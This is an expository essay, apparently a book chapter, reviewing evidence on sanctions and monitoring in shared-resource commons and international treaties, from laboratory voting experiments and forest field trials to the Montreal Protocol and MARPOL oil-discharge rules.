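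If money replaced a sense of obligation, escalating fines solve only part of the problem. Later late pick-ups become too expensive to treat as a service, but the first is still cheap, and a parent who had never been late may now feel entitled to one. In a commons, the damage from this would be limited. If each of Castellón's 1,000 households had committed one cheap theft every year, thefts would have reached 4 per cent of the 25,000 turns at the water, which is five times the recorded rate but far from ruinous. The limit would be higher if the village forgot offences quickly, or if every household used its cheap theft in the same drought.

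The day-care study had no centre with a rising fine, so it does not refute graduated sanctions. It is a fairer objection to the flat fines that De Moor and colleagues found in nearly all of the Dutch and Spanish rulebooks, and to Castellón if Glick was right that the fine there worked as a price. Even so, the parents' situation differed from a farmer's. The owner imposed the fine, and the parents had no say in it. Lateness hurt a teacher rather than the other parents, who had no reason to watch the door or to think worse of a latecomer. A farmer who takes water out of turn harms the neighbour standing beside the gate, and has to go on living next to him after paying the fine.

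Fines may also weaken goodwill by revealing how other people behave. Galbiati, Schlag and van der Weele (2013), in *Sanctions that signal*, point out that the decision to introduce a sanction can itself tell people that non-cooperation is common. This would be a particular danger for quasi-voluntary compliance, because someone who pays her share in the belief that others do may take a new penalty as evidence that they don't. A long-standing penalty gives no such evidence, which may be one reason why small fines did no visible harm where they had been in force for generations.

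### Penalties that people vote for

A fine might do less harm to goodwill if the people who face it have chosen it. *Achieving Compliance when Legal Sanctions are Non-deterrent* (Tyran and Feld, 2006) compared a contribution game without penalties, one with a severe penalty and one with a penalty too mild to make contributing profitable. When the experimenters imposed the rule, the severe penalty brought cooperation to 93 per cent, while the mild one did not achieve compliance. Compliance improved a great deal when players voted for the mild penalty themselves. Voting for it led players to expect more cooperation from others, and people tended to obey when they expected many others to, which is the mechanism Levi describes.

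A vote can also raise cooperation for reasons other than people being consulted. Groups that vote for penalties may contain more cooperative people, and everyone can infer this from the result. In 2010, Dal Bó and colleagues separated these effects by having everyone vote, then having the computer sometimes ignore the vote and choose the rule at random. This let them compare groups that voted the same way and got the same rule, but differed in whether their vote had decided it. Cooperation was still higher in the groups whose vote had decided the rule.

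Marcin, Robalo and Tausch (2016), in *Institutional Endogeneity and Third-party Punishment in Social Dilemmas*, used this procedure at Bonn University to study both the people who set the penalty and those who face it. They formed 76 groups of four. Three members played a contribution game for 20 rounds, and in each round they received 70 points and contributed all or nothing. Withholding earned a player 28 points more than contributing. The fourth member set a fine for withholding of at most 27 points, so withholding always left a player at least 1 point better off. The three players had first played 20 rounds without fines, with different partners, and then voted on whether to introduce them. A majority voted for fines in 48 of the 76 groups.

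Two sets of 23 groups voted for fines and got them, one because of the vote and the other by the computer's draw. The person setting the fines knew which had happened. The average fine was 14.4 per cent of the maximum (about 4 points) where the vote had counted, and 40.2 per cent (about 11 points) where the computer had decided. Free riders responded more strongly to each point of the milder fines.

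Over the whole game, the two sets of groups were equally efficient. The groups whose vote had counted contributed more at first, but the others, under stricter fines, caught up and eventually overtook them. So a vote did allow people to reach a given level of cooperation with lighter penalties. Lighter penalties did not do better in the long run, though, as they had in Van Klingeren and Buskens's experiment. This may be because the schedule of fines in Bonn stayed the same for all 20 rounds and ignored who had withheld before, so a persistent free rider never paid more for repeat offending.

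The strongest evidence that imposed penalties can backfire comes from a game closer to a real commons. In *Synergistic effects of voting and enforcement on internalized motivation to cooperate* (DeCaro, Janssen and Lee, 2015), 40 groups of four harvested tokens worth two cents each from a shared on-screen grid and could see each other's moves in real time. Some groups voted on conservation rules and others had rules imposed on them. Within each kind, only some groups could fine members who broke the rules.

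Groups that voted on their rules and could fine people who broke them did best, and they kept cooperating after the experimenters removed the fines. Groups that could fine people for breaking imposed rules did worst, even compared with groups that had imposed rules and no enforcement. However, DeCaro and colleagues had a small sample, with only 40 groups across four conditions.

*Endogenous vs. exogenous regulations in the commons* (2016) describes an experiment with a contrary result. Some groups chose their regulations, and others had the same regulations imposed on them. The experiment found no difference in how much the players took, except when the groups that chose their rules could also talk. Talking may explain part of the apparent effect of voting, since people who meet to vote usually talk as well.

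Formal penalties also cost money to set up and run. In *State or Nature* (Kamei, Putterman and Tyran, 2014), groups decided whether to have formal fines and how large to make them. These schemes were popular and efficient as long as they were free to set up. A real commons, by contrast, has to pay its guards whether or not anyone breaks the rules.

### What an hour in a laboratory leaves out

The participants in these experiments were mostly university students who did not know each other and would not meet again. Those in Sydney earned about 29 Australian dollars on average and those in Bonn about 13 euros. Their livelihoods did not depend on the result, and they could not gossip about free riders afterwards. The design therefore excluded several of the forces that Ostrom thought made small fines sufficient, including reputation, which the shuffled labels removed. If small penalties work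 under these conditions, they should work better among neighbours, but if they fail, as regular punishment did in the noisy game, they might still work in a village.

Real villages can also correct mistakes in ways the players could not. A student with a false record could not tell the others that he had contributed. A farmer accused before Valencia's water court can answer the charge on the spot, and the court can ask the guard what he saw. The harm that mistaken punishment did in the laboratory is therefore better read as an estimate of the harm it does when the accused get no hearing. That estimate may be quite accurate for large or scattered groups, whose members know each other only through records.

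Other laboratory conditions make punishment easier than it is in the field. Punishing costs a player a few cents and takes one click, and the target never learns who did it, whereas reporting a neighbour on a canal can start a feud. Players also cannot leave, so nobody has to consider whether an offender would rather quit than pay. The players' readiness to punish, which surprised theorists, might shrink considerably if they had to meet the offender at the next harvest.

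The voting experiments are also limited because they measure only what happens within an hour or so of a vote, among the people who cast it. Most farmers in Ostrom's cases inherited rules that their great-grandparents had drawn up, and could at best amend them. An experiment of 20 rounds cannot show whether people feel bound by an inherited rule because an ancestor voted for it or only because their neighbours keep it.

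## Measured forests and field trials of community monitoring

Researchers can count the trees in a forest or photograph it from space, so forests offer a check on rule-keeping that records of fines and laboratory games do not. If Ostrom is right, forests should be in better condition where users watch one another and punish offenders. Surveys of many forests can show whether monitoring and punishment are associated with better condition, but to find out whether monitoring causes the improvement, researchers have to choose at random which communities get monitors.

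### Enforcement and forest condition

The International Forestry Resources and Institutions program (IFRI) is a research network founded in 1992. Its teams visit villages in several countries and use the same forms everywhere to record the state of the forest, who uses it and under what rules. *The importance of rule enforcement to local level forest management* (2003), the conference paper behind a 2005 study by Gibson, Williams and Ostrom, used IFRI data on 172 user groups. It found that regular monitoring and sanctioning tended to be better predictors of good forest condition than other factors that researchers had thought important.

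The paper also argues that regular monitoring and sanctioning are necessary for success, but even a strong correlation cannot establish that. One healthy forest that nobody guards would refute the claim, and a remote forest with few users might well be one.

Chhatre and Agrawal (2008), in *Forest commons and local enforcement*, used IFRI data on 152 forests in nine countries to study how enforcement combines with other influences. Over the previous five years, 47 per cent of the forests had degraded, 37 per cent had regenerated and 15 per cent had not changed. Chhatre and Agrawal rated enforcement in each forest from 0 (none) to 5 (strict) and estimated how the chance of each outcome varied with it. Their model predicts the right outcome for nearly 70 per cent of the forests, compared with 47 per cent for guessing "degraded" every time.

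The chance of regeneration rose steadily with enforcement, and the chance of degradation fell. Where villagers relied heavily on a forest for firewood, its chance of regenerating was more than 60 per cent under strict enforcement and less than 20 per cent with none. Enforcement also seemed more effective where people were already working together. At a medium level of enforcement, forests where villagers planted saplings or cleared debris had a better than even chance of regenerating, compared with about 25 per cent for other forests.

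The number of users made little difference, but larger forests were more likely to have degraded. The largest covered more than 5,000 hectares, which a small group would struggle to patrol. This agrees with Ostrom's view that monitoring must be easy if it is to last. Valuable timber was a disadvantage only where enforcement was weak. Under strict enforcement, the chance of regeneration rose with a forest's commercial value and fell again only for the most valuable forests.

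These figures probably overstate what enforcement does. The judgement about each forest's condition came from interviews with users, forestry specialists, and the guards and monitors, who have an interest in reporting that the forest is recovering. The scale also rates how "successful" enforcement is, and an interviewer who has just seen a ruined forest may be reluctant to call its enforcement successful. Causation could run the other way too, because villagers have more reason to guard a forest that is recovering than one that is nearly gone. Both studies draw on the IFRI database, so the later one does not independently confirm the earlier.

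Andersson and colleagues avoided some of these problems in *Local Self-Governance of Forests in Bolivia* (2010). They combined interviews in a representative sample of 200 rural communities with satellite images, which do not depend on anyone's opinion of the forest. They suspected that researchers were neglecting the rest of self-government because they were so interested in monitoring. Monitoring often mattered in Bolivia, but communities' own rule-making and sanctioning were often at least as influential. One would expect this if monitoring helps mainly because offenders who are seen face consequences. The study does not show whether small penalties work better than large ones, because they examined sanctioning in general.

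### Conditional cooperators on patrol

A survey of this kind does little to explain why some groups watch and others do not. In *Conditional Cooperation and Costly Monitoring Explain Success in Forest Commons Management*, Rustagi, Engel and Kosfeld (2010) also measured the users' willingness to cooperate. They studied a forest in the Bale Mountains of Ethiopia, where cattle were eating the young trees. In 2000 the regional government began dividing the forest into blocks and giving each to a group of 18 to 30 households. Members could graze cattle and cut wood, but they had to maintain the forest and keep outsiders out. Each group paid a rent that rose if its block had few young trees. The whole group was responsible for the rent, so a member whose cattle did the damage paid no more than anyone else.

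In 2008 the researchers ran a game with 679 people from 49 groups. Each player received six one-birr notes, about a day's wage, and could put any number of them into a project shared with an anonymous partner. The project paid each player 0.75 birr for every birr either of them put in. A player lost a quarter of a birr on each note he gave, but if both gave everything, each took home 9 birr instead of 6.

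Each player also stated how much he would give for each amount his partner might give, from zero to six. Free riders answered zero every time, while conditional cooperators gave more as the partner gave more. Asking for all seven answers separates a person's disposition from his expectations, since someone who would match a generous partner but expects a mean one looks like a free rider in an ordinary game. A die roll decided whose stated answers would count, so the answers affected how much money players earned.

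Conditional cooperators spent about 32 hours a month patrolling the forest, 1.5 times as long as free riders. Groups with more conditional cooperators also had better forests. A share 10 percentage points higher was associated with about five more young trees per hectare, compared with an average of about 67 per hectare.

These results fit the idea of contingent compliance well. As Levi and Ostrom would expect, people whose compliance depended on other people's put more effort into monitoring. The game was played by anonymous partners who could not build a reputation, so it measured something that members brought with them to the forest. The results also suggest that the theoretical case against monitoring fails in practice because it assumes that everyone is a free rider.

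The reported patrol hours are weaker evidence than the tree measurements. According to a University of Warwick news release, nobody checks on the monitors, so a member could exaggerate. Free riders claimed about 21 hours a month, a lot of unpaid work for people who gave nothing to a partner in the game. Perhaps neighbours press them into it, or they use the time to look after their own cattle.

The order of events makes it hard to say what caused what. The programme counted trees in 2005, three years before the game, so people may have learned from a thriving forest that cooperation works. The count also classed trees with trunks up to 40 centimetres thick as "young". Trees of 20 centimetres or more are very unlikely to have grown in the five years since the programme began, so some of the difference between groups almost certainly predates the programme.

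Groups that cooperate more may also differ in other ways. *Market Exposure, Civic Values, and Rules* (Rustagi 2024) traces much of the variation in cooperation to distance from local markets, which grew up around military camps whose sites the army had chosen for defence. According to the University of Warwick, each extra hour's walk to market reduced reciprocity in the game, time spent on patrol and the making of grazing rules by more than 20 percentage points. Rustagi argues that people who sell livestock to strangers have to learn to deal honestly with them. If so, conditional cooperation has causes outside the forest, which makes it less likely that good forests created it. But markets can also affect forests directly by giving people a place to sell timber, so comparing groups by their distance from markets cannot show how much the patrols helped the forests.

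### Rules and goodwill together

In *The Interdependence of Formal Rules and Civic Capital in Commons Management*, Rustagi returned to the same forest to ask whether conditional cooperators, whose disposition he calls "civic capital", could succeed without written rules. Each of the 51 groups had decided for itself whether to ban grazing during the rains, when tree seeds germinate, and 46 per cent had banned it for two to five months.

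Groups with neither a ban nor a majority of conditional cooperators had an average of 48 young trees per hectare. Groups with such a majority but no ban did no better. Groups with only a ban had about 15 more trees per hectare, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Having both was associated with a further gain of 35 trees per hectare, which was statistically significant. When Rustagi allowed for other differences among the groups, a ban without such a majority was associated with fewer trees. He suggests that people become frustrated with rules that nobody enforces, or that free riders in these groups punish those who try to enforce them.

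Among conditional cooperators, those in groups with a ban differed from the rest in the ways that Levi's theory would predict.

| Conditional cooperators' answers | No grazing ban | Grazing ban |
|---|---|---|
| Hours a month spent watching the forest | 22 | 41 |
| Expected chance that someone who deforests is punished | 47% | 93% |
| Perceived likelihood of activities that cause deforestation | 76% | 40% |
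| Notes they expected an anonymous partner to give in the game (of 6) | 2.6 | 3.2 |

The game had no penalties, so the threat of punishment in the game cannot explain the higher expectation in the last row. People who lived under an enforced rule apparently expected better behaviour from others even where nobody could enforce anything. This is the closest the field evidence comes to showing the reassurance that Levi thought coercion gives honest taxpayers. But people who already trusted one another may have found it easier to agree on a ban.

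Rustagi's best defence against that objection is based on what cattle eat. They eat the leaves of broadleaf trees, especially *Hagenia abyssinica*, and mostly leave conifers alone. If groups with both a ban and conditional cooperators simply had richer soil or better rain, all their trees should do well. He found no effect on young conifers, a clear effect on young broadleaf trees and the largest effect on *Hagenia*. He also compared 23 pairs of neighbouring groups in which only one had both a ban and conditional cooperators. The group with both had 15 to 20 more young trees per hectare.

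The pattern is strong evidence that cattle made the difference, but not that the written ban did. Households in some groups may have kept their animals off young trees long before the programme and then written down what they already did. That would produce the same mixture of species and also explain the thick trunks. A second count in 2012–13, after the game, gave similar results for the 27 groups it covered, but mostly the same groups did well both times. The sample of 51 groups is also small for an analysis that adjusts for about a dozen characteristics as well as clan and village.

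The groups Rustagi studied punished repeat breaches more severely. A first breach of the ban brought a warning, the second and third brought a fine for each animal, and a fourth could bring expulsion. These graduated sanctions are a modern example of Ostrom's fifth principle, and groups that used them and had enough conditional cooperators did well. But Rustagi reports the same scale for groups with a ban in general, so there are no groups with flat fines for comparison.

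### What makes a group watch

*Drivers of compliance monitoring in forest commons*, by Epstein, Gurney and colleagues, compared 15 possible influences on monitoring in 177 forest user groups. Groups were more likely to monitor when they had designed the rules themselves, which agrees with Ostrom's third principle and with some of the voting experiments. Larger groups were also more likely to monitor, contrary to what Olson's theory would suggest. Thirty households can share patrols more easily than five. Leadership mattered in some settings, such as small groups close to a market.

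Groups near a market and groups far from one were both more likely to monitor than groups in between, whereas in Ethiopia patrolling declined with distance from markets. Both findings could hold if all the Ethiopian groups, whose nearest market was about three hours' walk away on average, were within the range where monitoring declines with distance, but this is a guess.

Surveys cannot easily isolate the effect of monitoring, because a group that writes its own rules, has capable leaders and can fill a rota probably has other strengths that help its forest. Statistical controls can account only for the strengths that researchers measured.

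### Trials in six countries

Ferraro and Agrawal (2021), in *Synthesizing evidence in sustainability science through harmonized experiments*, note that Ostrom and later researchers have named more than a dozen features that are supposed to help communities manage a shared resource. Slough, Rubenson and colleagues (2021), in *Adoption of community monitoring improves common pool resource management across contexts*, randomly assigned one of these features, community monitoring. They introduced it in 400 communities in six countries and collected the same data in 347 communities without it. Because assignment was random, the two groups should have been alike in leadership, trust and everything else, apart from chance differences.

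| Country | Resource | Main threat | Communities with monitoring | Communities without | Months | Main measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Groundwater | Drought, overuse | 80 | 40 | 12 | Electricity used by wells |
| China | Surface water | Pollution by residents and industry | 80 | 80 | 15 | Pollutants in the water |
| Costa Rica | Groundwater | Drought, overuse | 81 | 80 | 12 | Electricity used by wells, water quality |
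| Liberia | Forest | Overcutting by residents | 60 | 60 | 12 | Forest loss |
| Peru | Forest | Extraction by outsiders | 39 | 37 | 13 | Forest loss |
| Uganda | Forest | Overcutting by residents | 60 | 50 | 12 | Forest loss, forest quality |

The programmes were similar across countries. Organisers, usually from non-governmental organisations, held workshops everywhere except in China, where the trial took place in city neighbourhoods. They then chose and trained local monitors, paid them to report monthly or quarterly, and shared the findings with residents through fliers or meetings. In most countries the findings also went to whoever managed the resource.

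Across the six trials, Slough and colleagues found that monitoring modestly reduced use of the resource and made residents somewhat more satisfied and better informed. Purohit adds in a summary, *Adoption of Community Monitoring Improves Common Pool Resource Management Across Contexts*, that the effects were greatest where overuse was most serious. Monitoring had no consistent effect on stewardship, meaning people's disapproval of behaviour that damages the resource and their willingness to help protect it. Stewardship rose in Liberia and fell in Peru, which the researchers attributed to differences in existing institutions.

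Unlike the long-lived commons, the trials can show whether monitoring causes better management. It appears to, at least a little and for a year, even in communities that had not come up with the idea themselves. The average effect also includes failures, because communities that were offered monitoring and did not take it up still count among the 400.

Most of those failures were in Brazil. In the other five countries, at least 80 per cent of communities monitored in every quarter. In Brazil fewer did so, and the number fell as the year went on. Purohit mentions that the organisers there were less present in the villages and that the water-measuring devices did not work in some villages. *Understanding uptake of community groundwater monitoring in rural Brazil* reports that communities were also less likely to take part when their leaders or residents found it hard to coordinate. Groundwater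 is also hard to monitor because nobody can see at a glance how far the water table has dropped.

The trials are a limited test of Ostrom's theory because an outside organisation overcame second-order free riding by paying the monitors. High participation therefore does not show that monitoring would last, although Purohit takes it as a hopeful sign. A trial in which the community had to pay its own monitors would be a harder test.

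In Peru, by contrast, the people cutting the trees were mostly outsiders. Satellites detect deforestation in the Amazon early, but the alerts seldom reach the people who live there. *Satellite-based deforestation alerts with training and incentives for patrolling facilitate community monitoring* (Slough, Kopas and Urpelainen, 2021) describes a programme that gave indigenous communities the alerts and trained and paid members to patrol. The Rainforest Foundation (2021), an advocacy group, reported that forest loss was 52 per cent lower than in the comparison communities in the first year and 21 per cent lower in the second. The figures are encouraging, but they come from a press release, and 76 communities are not many for measuring something as uneven as forest loss. They also concern communities defending their land against intruders. Liberia and Uganda are better tests of whether neighbours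 keep a rule because they see one another keeping it.

### Cutting where nobody looks

The most troubling result came from Uganda, where *Can community monitoring save the commons?* (Eisenbarth, Graham and Rigterink, 2021) examined whether villagers who faced monitors in one part of the forest would go to another. The University of Exeter's account of the study describes such displacement as a real concern that programme designers need to guard against. Eisenbarth suggested that if people moved because they feared sanctions, monitors should cover more of the forest or keep villagers from predicting which parts were unwatched.

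Displacement can make monitoring look much more effective than it is. Suppose patrols reduce the yearly loss in a watched block from 10 hectares to 6, but the loss in an unwatched block next to it rises from 10 to 13. Measuring only the watched block would suggest that the patrols saved 4 hectares, when the village had saved only 1. Surveys that compare guarded forests with unguarded ones are even more prone to this error, because the smaller loss in the guarded forest and the larger loss next to it both widen the gap.

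The shift to unwatched forest is also some evidence that the programme worked by deterrence and not through quasi-voluntary compliance. A villager who keeps a rule because others keep it has little reason to move to forest where no one is watching, as someone who merely fears being caught would. The Ugandan researchers concluded that monitoring ultimately depends on self-restraint, which may require a change in norms that a year of monitoring had not produced. However, a year is a short time for people to learn that they can rely on their neighbours, and the villagers may not have thought that any rule covered the unwatched forest.

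Unpredictable patrols would deter rule-breaking through fear of being caught, with less patrolling than complete coverage requires, as the inspection game implies. They might do less to reassure honest villagers that others are following the rules, because villagers who cannot tell which parts of the forest the patrols watched also cannot tell how much to trust a clean report.

### Outside oversight and longer spans

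In all six trials, outsiders introduced monitoring and then left it to local people. In *Leadership accountability in community-based forest management*, Kahsay, Bulte and colleagues instead added monitoring to an existing community forestry programme in Ethiopia to hold its leaders to account, and distinguished monitoring by members from monitoring by the authorities. Their evidence favours government oversight. This seems to count against Ostrom's fourth principle, that monitors should answer to the users, but outside supervision of leaders is compatible with local monitoring of everyone else. The *marken* also had trouble with lax officers, and members who depend on a leader for access to the forest may be badly placed to complain about him.

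Few studies follow communities for longer than a year or two. *Designing effective land management programmes for both people and the environment* (2025), a brief from the International Initiative for Impact Evaluation (3ie), summarises 3ie's systematic review of 60 programmes in low- and middle-income countries. Programmes that handed land management and monitoring to local people led to more investment in forests, more monitoring and higher incomes. They also reduced the area people used for farm and forest products. The review found no significant effect on other long-term outcomes for people or the environment, and most of its calculations combined fewer than ten programmes.

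Only protected areas such as national parks, where the state restricts use, produced significant reductions in deforestation, and these were slight. The result does not show that parks work and villages fail, because the review included only studies that measured effects on people as well as on nature. This left out 378 others, many of them evaluations of parks. The programmes it grouped under local management also differed widely, and many gave communities new powers along with new monitors, so the review cannot separate the effect of monitoring from the effect of those powers. In one Kenyan community conservation programme, land degradation persisted and in some areas got worse after the programme ended. A joint forest scheme in Tanzania struggled because the villages had no by-laws, which agrees with Rustagi's finding that goodwill is not enough without a rule to enforce.

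### The missing trial of graduated penalties

This research tests monitoring far better than it tests Ostrom's fifth principle, graduated sanctions. The six trials randomly assigned monitors, training and information, but left penalties to each place's existing institutions. The researchers asked residents whether they expected misuse to be punished, which helps explain how monitoring works but does not compare one kind of penalty with another. The forest surveys mostly measure how strictly groups enforce their rules, so a village that fines every offender heavily and one that starts with a warning and follows through would both score high.

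Researchers could, in principle, run a field trial of graduated penalties by helping some villages adopt a rising scale of fines and others a flat fine, with the same monitors in both. But the two systems differ mainly in how they treat repeat offenders, who are rare. If monitors in each village caught three of 30 households in a year, and one offender in ten was caught again that year, nobody would reach the second step in nearly three villages out of four. A trial as long as those in the six countries would therefore mostly compare small first fines with large ones. Showing what happens when the fines rise would take several years, or villages with much more cheating.

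## The record of treaties between states

States that sign a treaty are in much the same position as farmers who share a canal with no court above them. No outside power can make them keep their word, and a state that punishes a cheat bears the burden while all the others benefit. Cheating can also be harder to detect under a treaty, because a farmer can see his neighbour's gate but a government often cannot see what happens inside another country's factories.

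### Help or punishment

In the 1990s, scholars disagreed about how much treaties depend on punishment. *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) argued that they depend on it very little. Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, American lawyers who had both served in government, thought that states seldom decide to break a treaty by weighing the gains. In their view, officials follow rules out of routine, and governments have usually shaped a treaty to suit their interests before signing it. Most governments also feel some obligation to keep it. The article cites Ostrom's communities as evidence that norms can hold without a sovereign.

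Chayes and Chayes concede that statistics cannot prove states' willingness to comply with treaties. Any count of compliance would have to weigh Iraq's respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. They adopt this willingness as a working assumption because it directs attention to breaches that diplomats can do something about.

Chayes and Chayes attribute many treaty breaches to vague wording, and others to a lack of money or skill. Four years after governments signed the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, only about half the members had fully reported their yearly use of the chemicals it controls. A group of experts found that most of the others were developing countries that could not compile the figures without help. Countries may also breach a treaty because they need years to rebuild an industry. Fining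 any of these states would achieve little. Chayes and Chayes recommend technical and financial help, better ways to settle disputes about meaning, and more openness about what each state is doing.

For the few states that cheat deliberately, they rely on what they call "jawboning". The other parties ask the suspect to explain itself, examine each excuse and remove the cause of any that is genuine, until the state must either conform or openly defy the treaty. This resembles the lowest steps of graduated sanctions, with few harsher penalties to follow.

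The main example is a Soviet radar station near Krasnoyarsk. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited American and Soviet defences against nuclear missiles, and required both countries to place early-warning radars at the edge of their territory, facing outward. The Krasnoyarsk radar stood some 700 kilometres from the nearest border and pointed across Siberia. The Soviet Union claimed that the station tracked spacecraft. The United States objected for years without leaving the treaty, and the Soviet Union finally admitted the breach and agreed to remove the radar.

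Besides using persuasion, the United States made progress on later arms agreements depend on the outcome. American leniency may have contributed to the breach. The Soviet Union had earlier placed radars as far as 400 kilometres from the border, and some observers thought that American silence about these encouraged it to go further at Krasnoyarsk. The treaty outlived the dispute and ended in 2002, when the United States legally withdrew to build missile defences.

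Chayes and Chayes also argue that a treaty needs only an "acceptable" level of compliance, much as American police tolerate drivers who go ten miles an hour over the limit. Most members will keep complying despite some cheating, as the villagers of Yamanaka did, but a regime may collapse once cheating passes a critical point or a major state defects. When the parties to the treaty on endangered species banned the ivory trade in 1989, Japan had a legal right to opt out, and other members feared that this would wreck the ban. Japan accepted the ban after the United States hinted at trade sanctions and Japan risked losing its chance to host the next conference.

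Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, replied that high compliance often shows only that a treaty requires little. They imagine a school board member whose district has cut orchestra rehearsals by 75 per cent. She attends fifteen concerts there and fifteen in a rival district that made no cuts, and the orchestras make similarly few mistakes. She concludes that rehearsals are useless, but her district's orchestras have probably switched to easier music. States also choose what they sign, and they avoid treaties they expect members to break.

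Downs and colleagues call a treaty "deep" if it makes states act very differently than they would have without it. They model two countries that each start with tariffs of 100 per cent and punish cheating by suspending their agreement for a time. Suspending it for two periods is enough to deter cheating on a tariff cut of 5 per cent, but even a permanent suspension cannot deter cheating on a cut of more than about 37 per cent. As the cut gets deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty.

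This problem is worse when countries can't easily see each other's violations. Suppose two countries share a lake, and each unit of pollution that one removes is worth 10 a year to the other. Removing one unit costs 1, removing three costs 9 and removing five costs 25. A country that secretly stops cleaning up saves that cost, but its neighbour has a one-in-five chance of noticing. If it notices, both countries stop cleaning up for a number of years.

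| Units each country removes | Yearly benefit of the treaty to each | Saved by cheating for a year | Years of suspension needed to deter it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 21 | 9 | 3 |
| 5 | 25 | 25 | 6 |

If the neighbour noticed every breach, two years would protect even the most ambitious treaty. The deterrence condition is the same as in the game models, except that the size of the temptation now depends on what the parties agree to.

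The arms treaties of the Cold War fit this argument fairly well. According to Downs and colleagues, the second Strategic Arms Limitation treaty allowed each side to increase its nuclear weapons by 50 to 70 per cent. They also consider the Montreal Protocol shallow, because most of the early cuts came before countries ratified it. Trade agreements became deeper over time, and their enforcement became stronger. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the losing side in a dispute could veto the ruling. Its successor, the World Trade Organization, founded in 1995, made rulings binding unless every member rejected them. That lasted until December 2019, when its appeals body had too few judges to hear appeals because the United States had blocked new appointments. A losing state could then once again stall a ruling, this time by appealing.

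Downs and colleagues also found cheating that neither vague terms nor poverty explains. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s let the United States convert two battle cruisers into aircraft carriers of up to 33,000 tons each, but both came out at nearly 36,000. A Japanese cruiser exceeded its announced size by 20 per cent. It is implausible that either navy was unable to weigh its ships.

Downs and colleagues measure a treaty's depth against what states would have done without it, which nobody can observe. The agreements that ended the Cold War made large cuts in missiles and conventional forces with no provision for enforcement. Downs and colleagues concede that these look like exceptions, but suggest that they may be shallower than they seem because the Soviet system was collapsing. If every deep treaty that survives without enforcement can be reinterpreted as shallow, no evidence could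 count against the theory.

The argument also bears on Ostrom's villages, where light fines might have been enough because the rules required little. This may be true of some of the Dutch *marken*, but it is less convincing for Castellón, where the temptation to break the rules was strong. However, farmers there also had neighbours watching at the gate, and most treaties have nothing comparable.

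### Four treaties compared

Political scientist Xinyuan Dai points out that scholars who credited international institutions with supplying information about compliance rarely examined how the institutions did so. The arrangements differ widely, as four regimes show.

| Problem | Who watches | What they can see | What can follow a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oil discharged by tankers | Port inspectors, patrol aircraft, satellites | Equipment on board, and slicks on the water | Detention in port, or prosecution |
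| Damage to the ozone layer | Governments reporting on themselves, and scientists sampling the air | Total emissions, and their source if a station is close enough | Assistance, then a caution, then loss of treaty rights |
| Spread of nuclear weapons | Inspectors from an international agency | Declared material, and hidden sites if someone finds a lead | Referral to the UN Security Council |
| Biological weapons | No standing body | Very little | A complaint to the Security Council |

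### Tankers and a rule that ports could check

Until the 1950s, a tanker that had delivered its cargo usually filled some of its tanks with seawater for stability on the voyage back and washed out the others. Mitchell (1995), in *International Regulation of Intentional Discharges of Oil into the Ocean*, explains that about 0.4 per cent of the cargo stuck to the tank walls. For an average tanker this came to 400 tons, which the captain pumped overboard with the dirty water before reaching port. Tankers released at least a million tons a year this way, about twice as much as they spilled in accidents.

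From 1954, governments tried to limit how much oil a captain could discharge. The rules in the MARPOL convention, the main treaty on pollution from ships, became strict on paper. Near the coast, ships were not allowed to leave a visible trace of oil. Farther out, a ship could release up to 60 litres of oil a mile, and no more than one part in 15,000 of its cargo capacity over a whole voyage. A tanker with 400 tons of oil left in its tanks could legally release less than 7 tons.

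Captains could break these rules at night and far from land. Even when an aircraft spotted an offence in the open sea, only the tanker's flag state, the country where it was registered, could prosecute under the 60-litre rule. The whole-voyage limit was easier to check, because a tanker that arrived at an oil terminal with clean tanks had obviously dumped what was in them. But the inspectors at the terminal worked for oil-exporting states, which had little to gain from cleaner beaches elsewhere. Downs and colleagues report that between 1954 and 1978 discharges were three to thirty times the legal limit.

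In 1978, governments added a rule that new tankers above a certain size must have separate tanks for ballast water, so that it never touched the oil. Older tankers could instead fit equipment that washed the tanks with crude oil. Any port could inspect a ship for this equipment and detain it if it failed. Mitchell (1994), in *Regime design matters*, found that compliance with the equipment rule was much higher than with the discharge limits. Chayes and Chayes put compliance with the equipment rule at close to 100 per cent.

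The comparison between the requirement for separate ballast tanks and the discharge limits is one of the best in the literature on treaties, because the same countries were regulating the same industry in the same years. It also counts against the idea that states and firms comply only when little is at stake. Separate ballast tanks added about 5 million dollars to the price of a tanker and 1,500 dollars to each voyage, and the owner got nothing back. Careful handling under the discharge limits could have saved 17,000 dollars' worth of oil a voyage, though on an independent tanker much of that saving presumably went to the owner of the cargo.

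Both sides of the compliance debate cite the case in support. Chayes and Chayes emphasise that the rule became easy to monitor, while Downs and colleagues emphasise the penalty. Detention cost an owner about 20,000 dollars a day, far more than a typical fine. It would have taken 250 days of detention to match the price of the ballast tanks, so the daily cost alone may not have deterred everyone. But ports could hold a ship until it no longer threatened the sea, and an owner who eventually had to meet the standard gained nothing by evading it. The penalty could work this way only because inspectors could see the offence.

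The equipment rule also reduced the number of opportunities to cheat. A captain could be tempted to pump out oil on every voyage, but an owner decides how to build a ship only once. Mitchell therefore says that the rule prevented violations rather than deterring them. The Japanese villages that closed their mountains except on set days had similarly replaced a limit that was hard to measure with a rule that anyone could check.

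Getting the rule adopted was still difficult because most shipping states objected to the expense. Mitchell (1993), in *Intentional Oil Pollution*, a paper presented at Ostrom's research workshop in Indiana, traces the change to the United States taking over leadership from Britain. Britain had moderate influence and a fairly mild commitment, while the United States wanted much stricter rules and had the power to press for them. It had proposed double hulls, which cost even more, and other states accepted ballast tanks largely to avoid them. *Heterogeneities at Two Levels* (1994) draws the general lesson that differences in power and preferences made the stronger rules possible. Ostrom's long-lasting villages, which were fairly equal, overcame second-order free riding in a different way. Here, one powerful member wanted the result enough to take on most of the burden of getting it.

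Ships can comply with a visible rule without achieving its purpose. Later rules require ships to treat ballast water so that it does not carry living organisms from one sea to another. Chen, in *Why ballast water rules approve systems but do not police discharges*, criticizes regulators for checking whether a ship has an approved system but not enforcing the quality of the water it discharges. A rule requiring separate ballast tanks is less prone to this problem, because water that never touches oil cannot carry it overboard.

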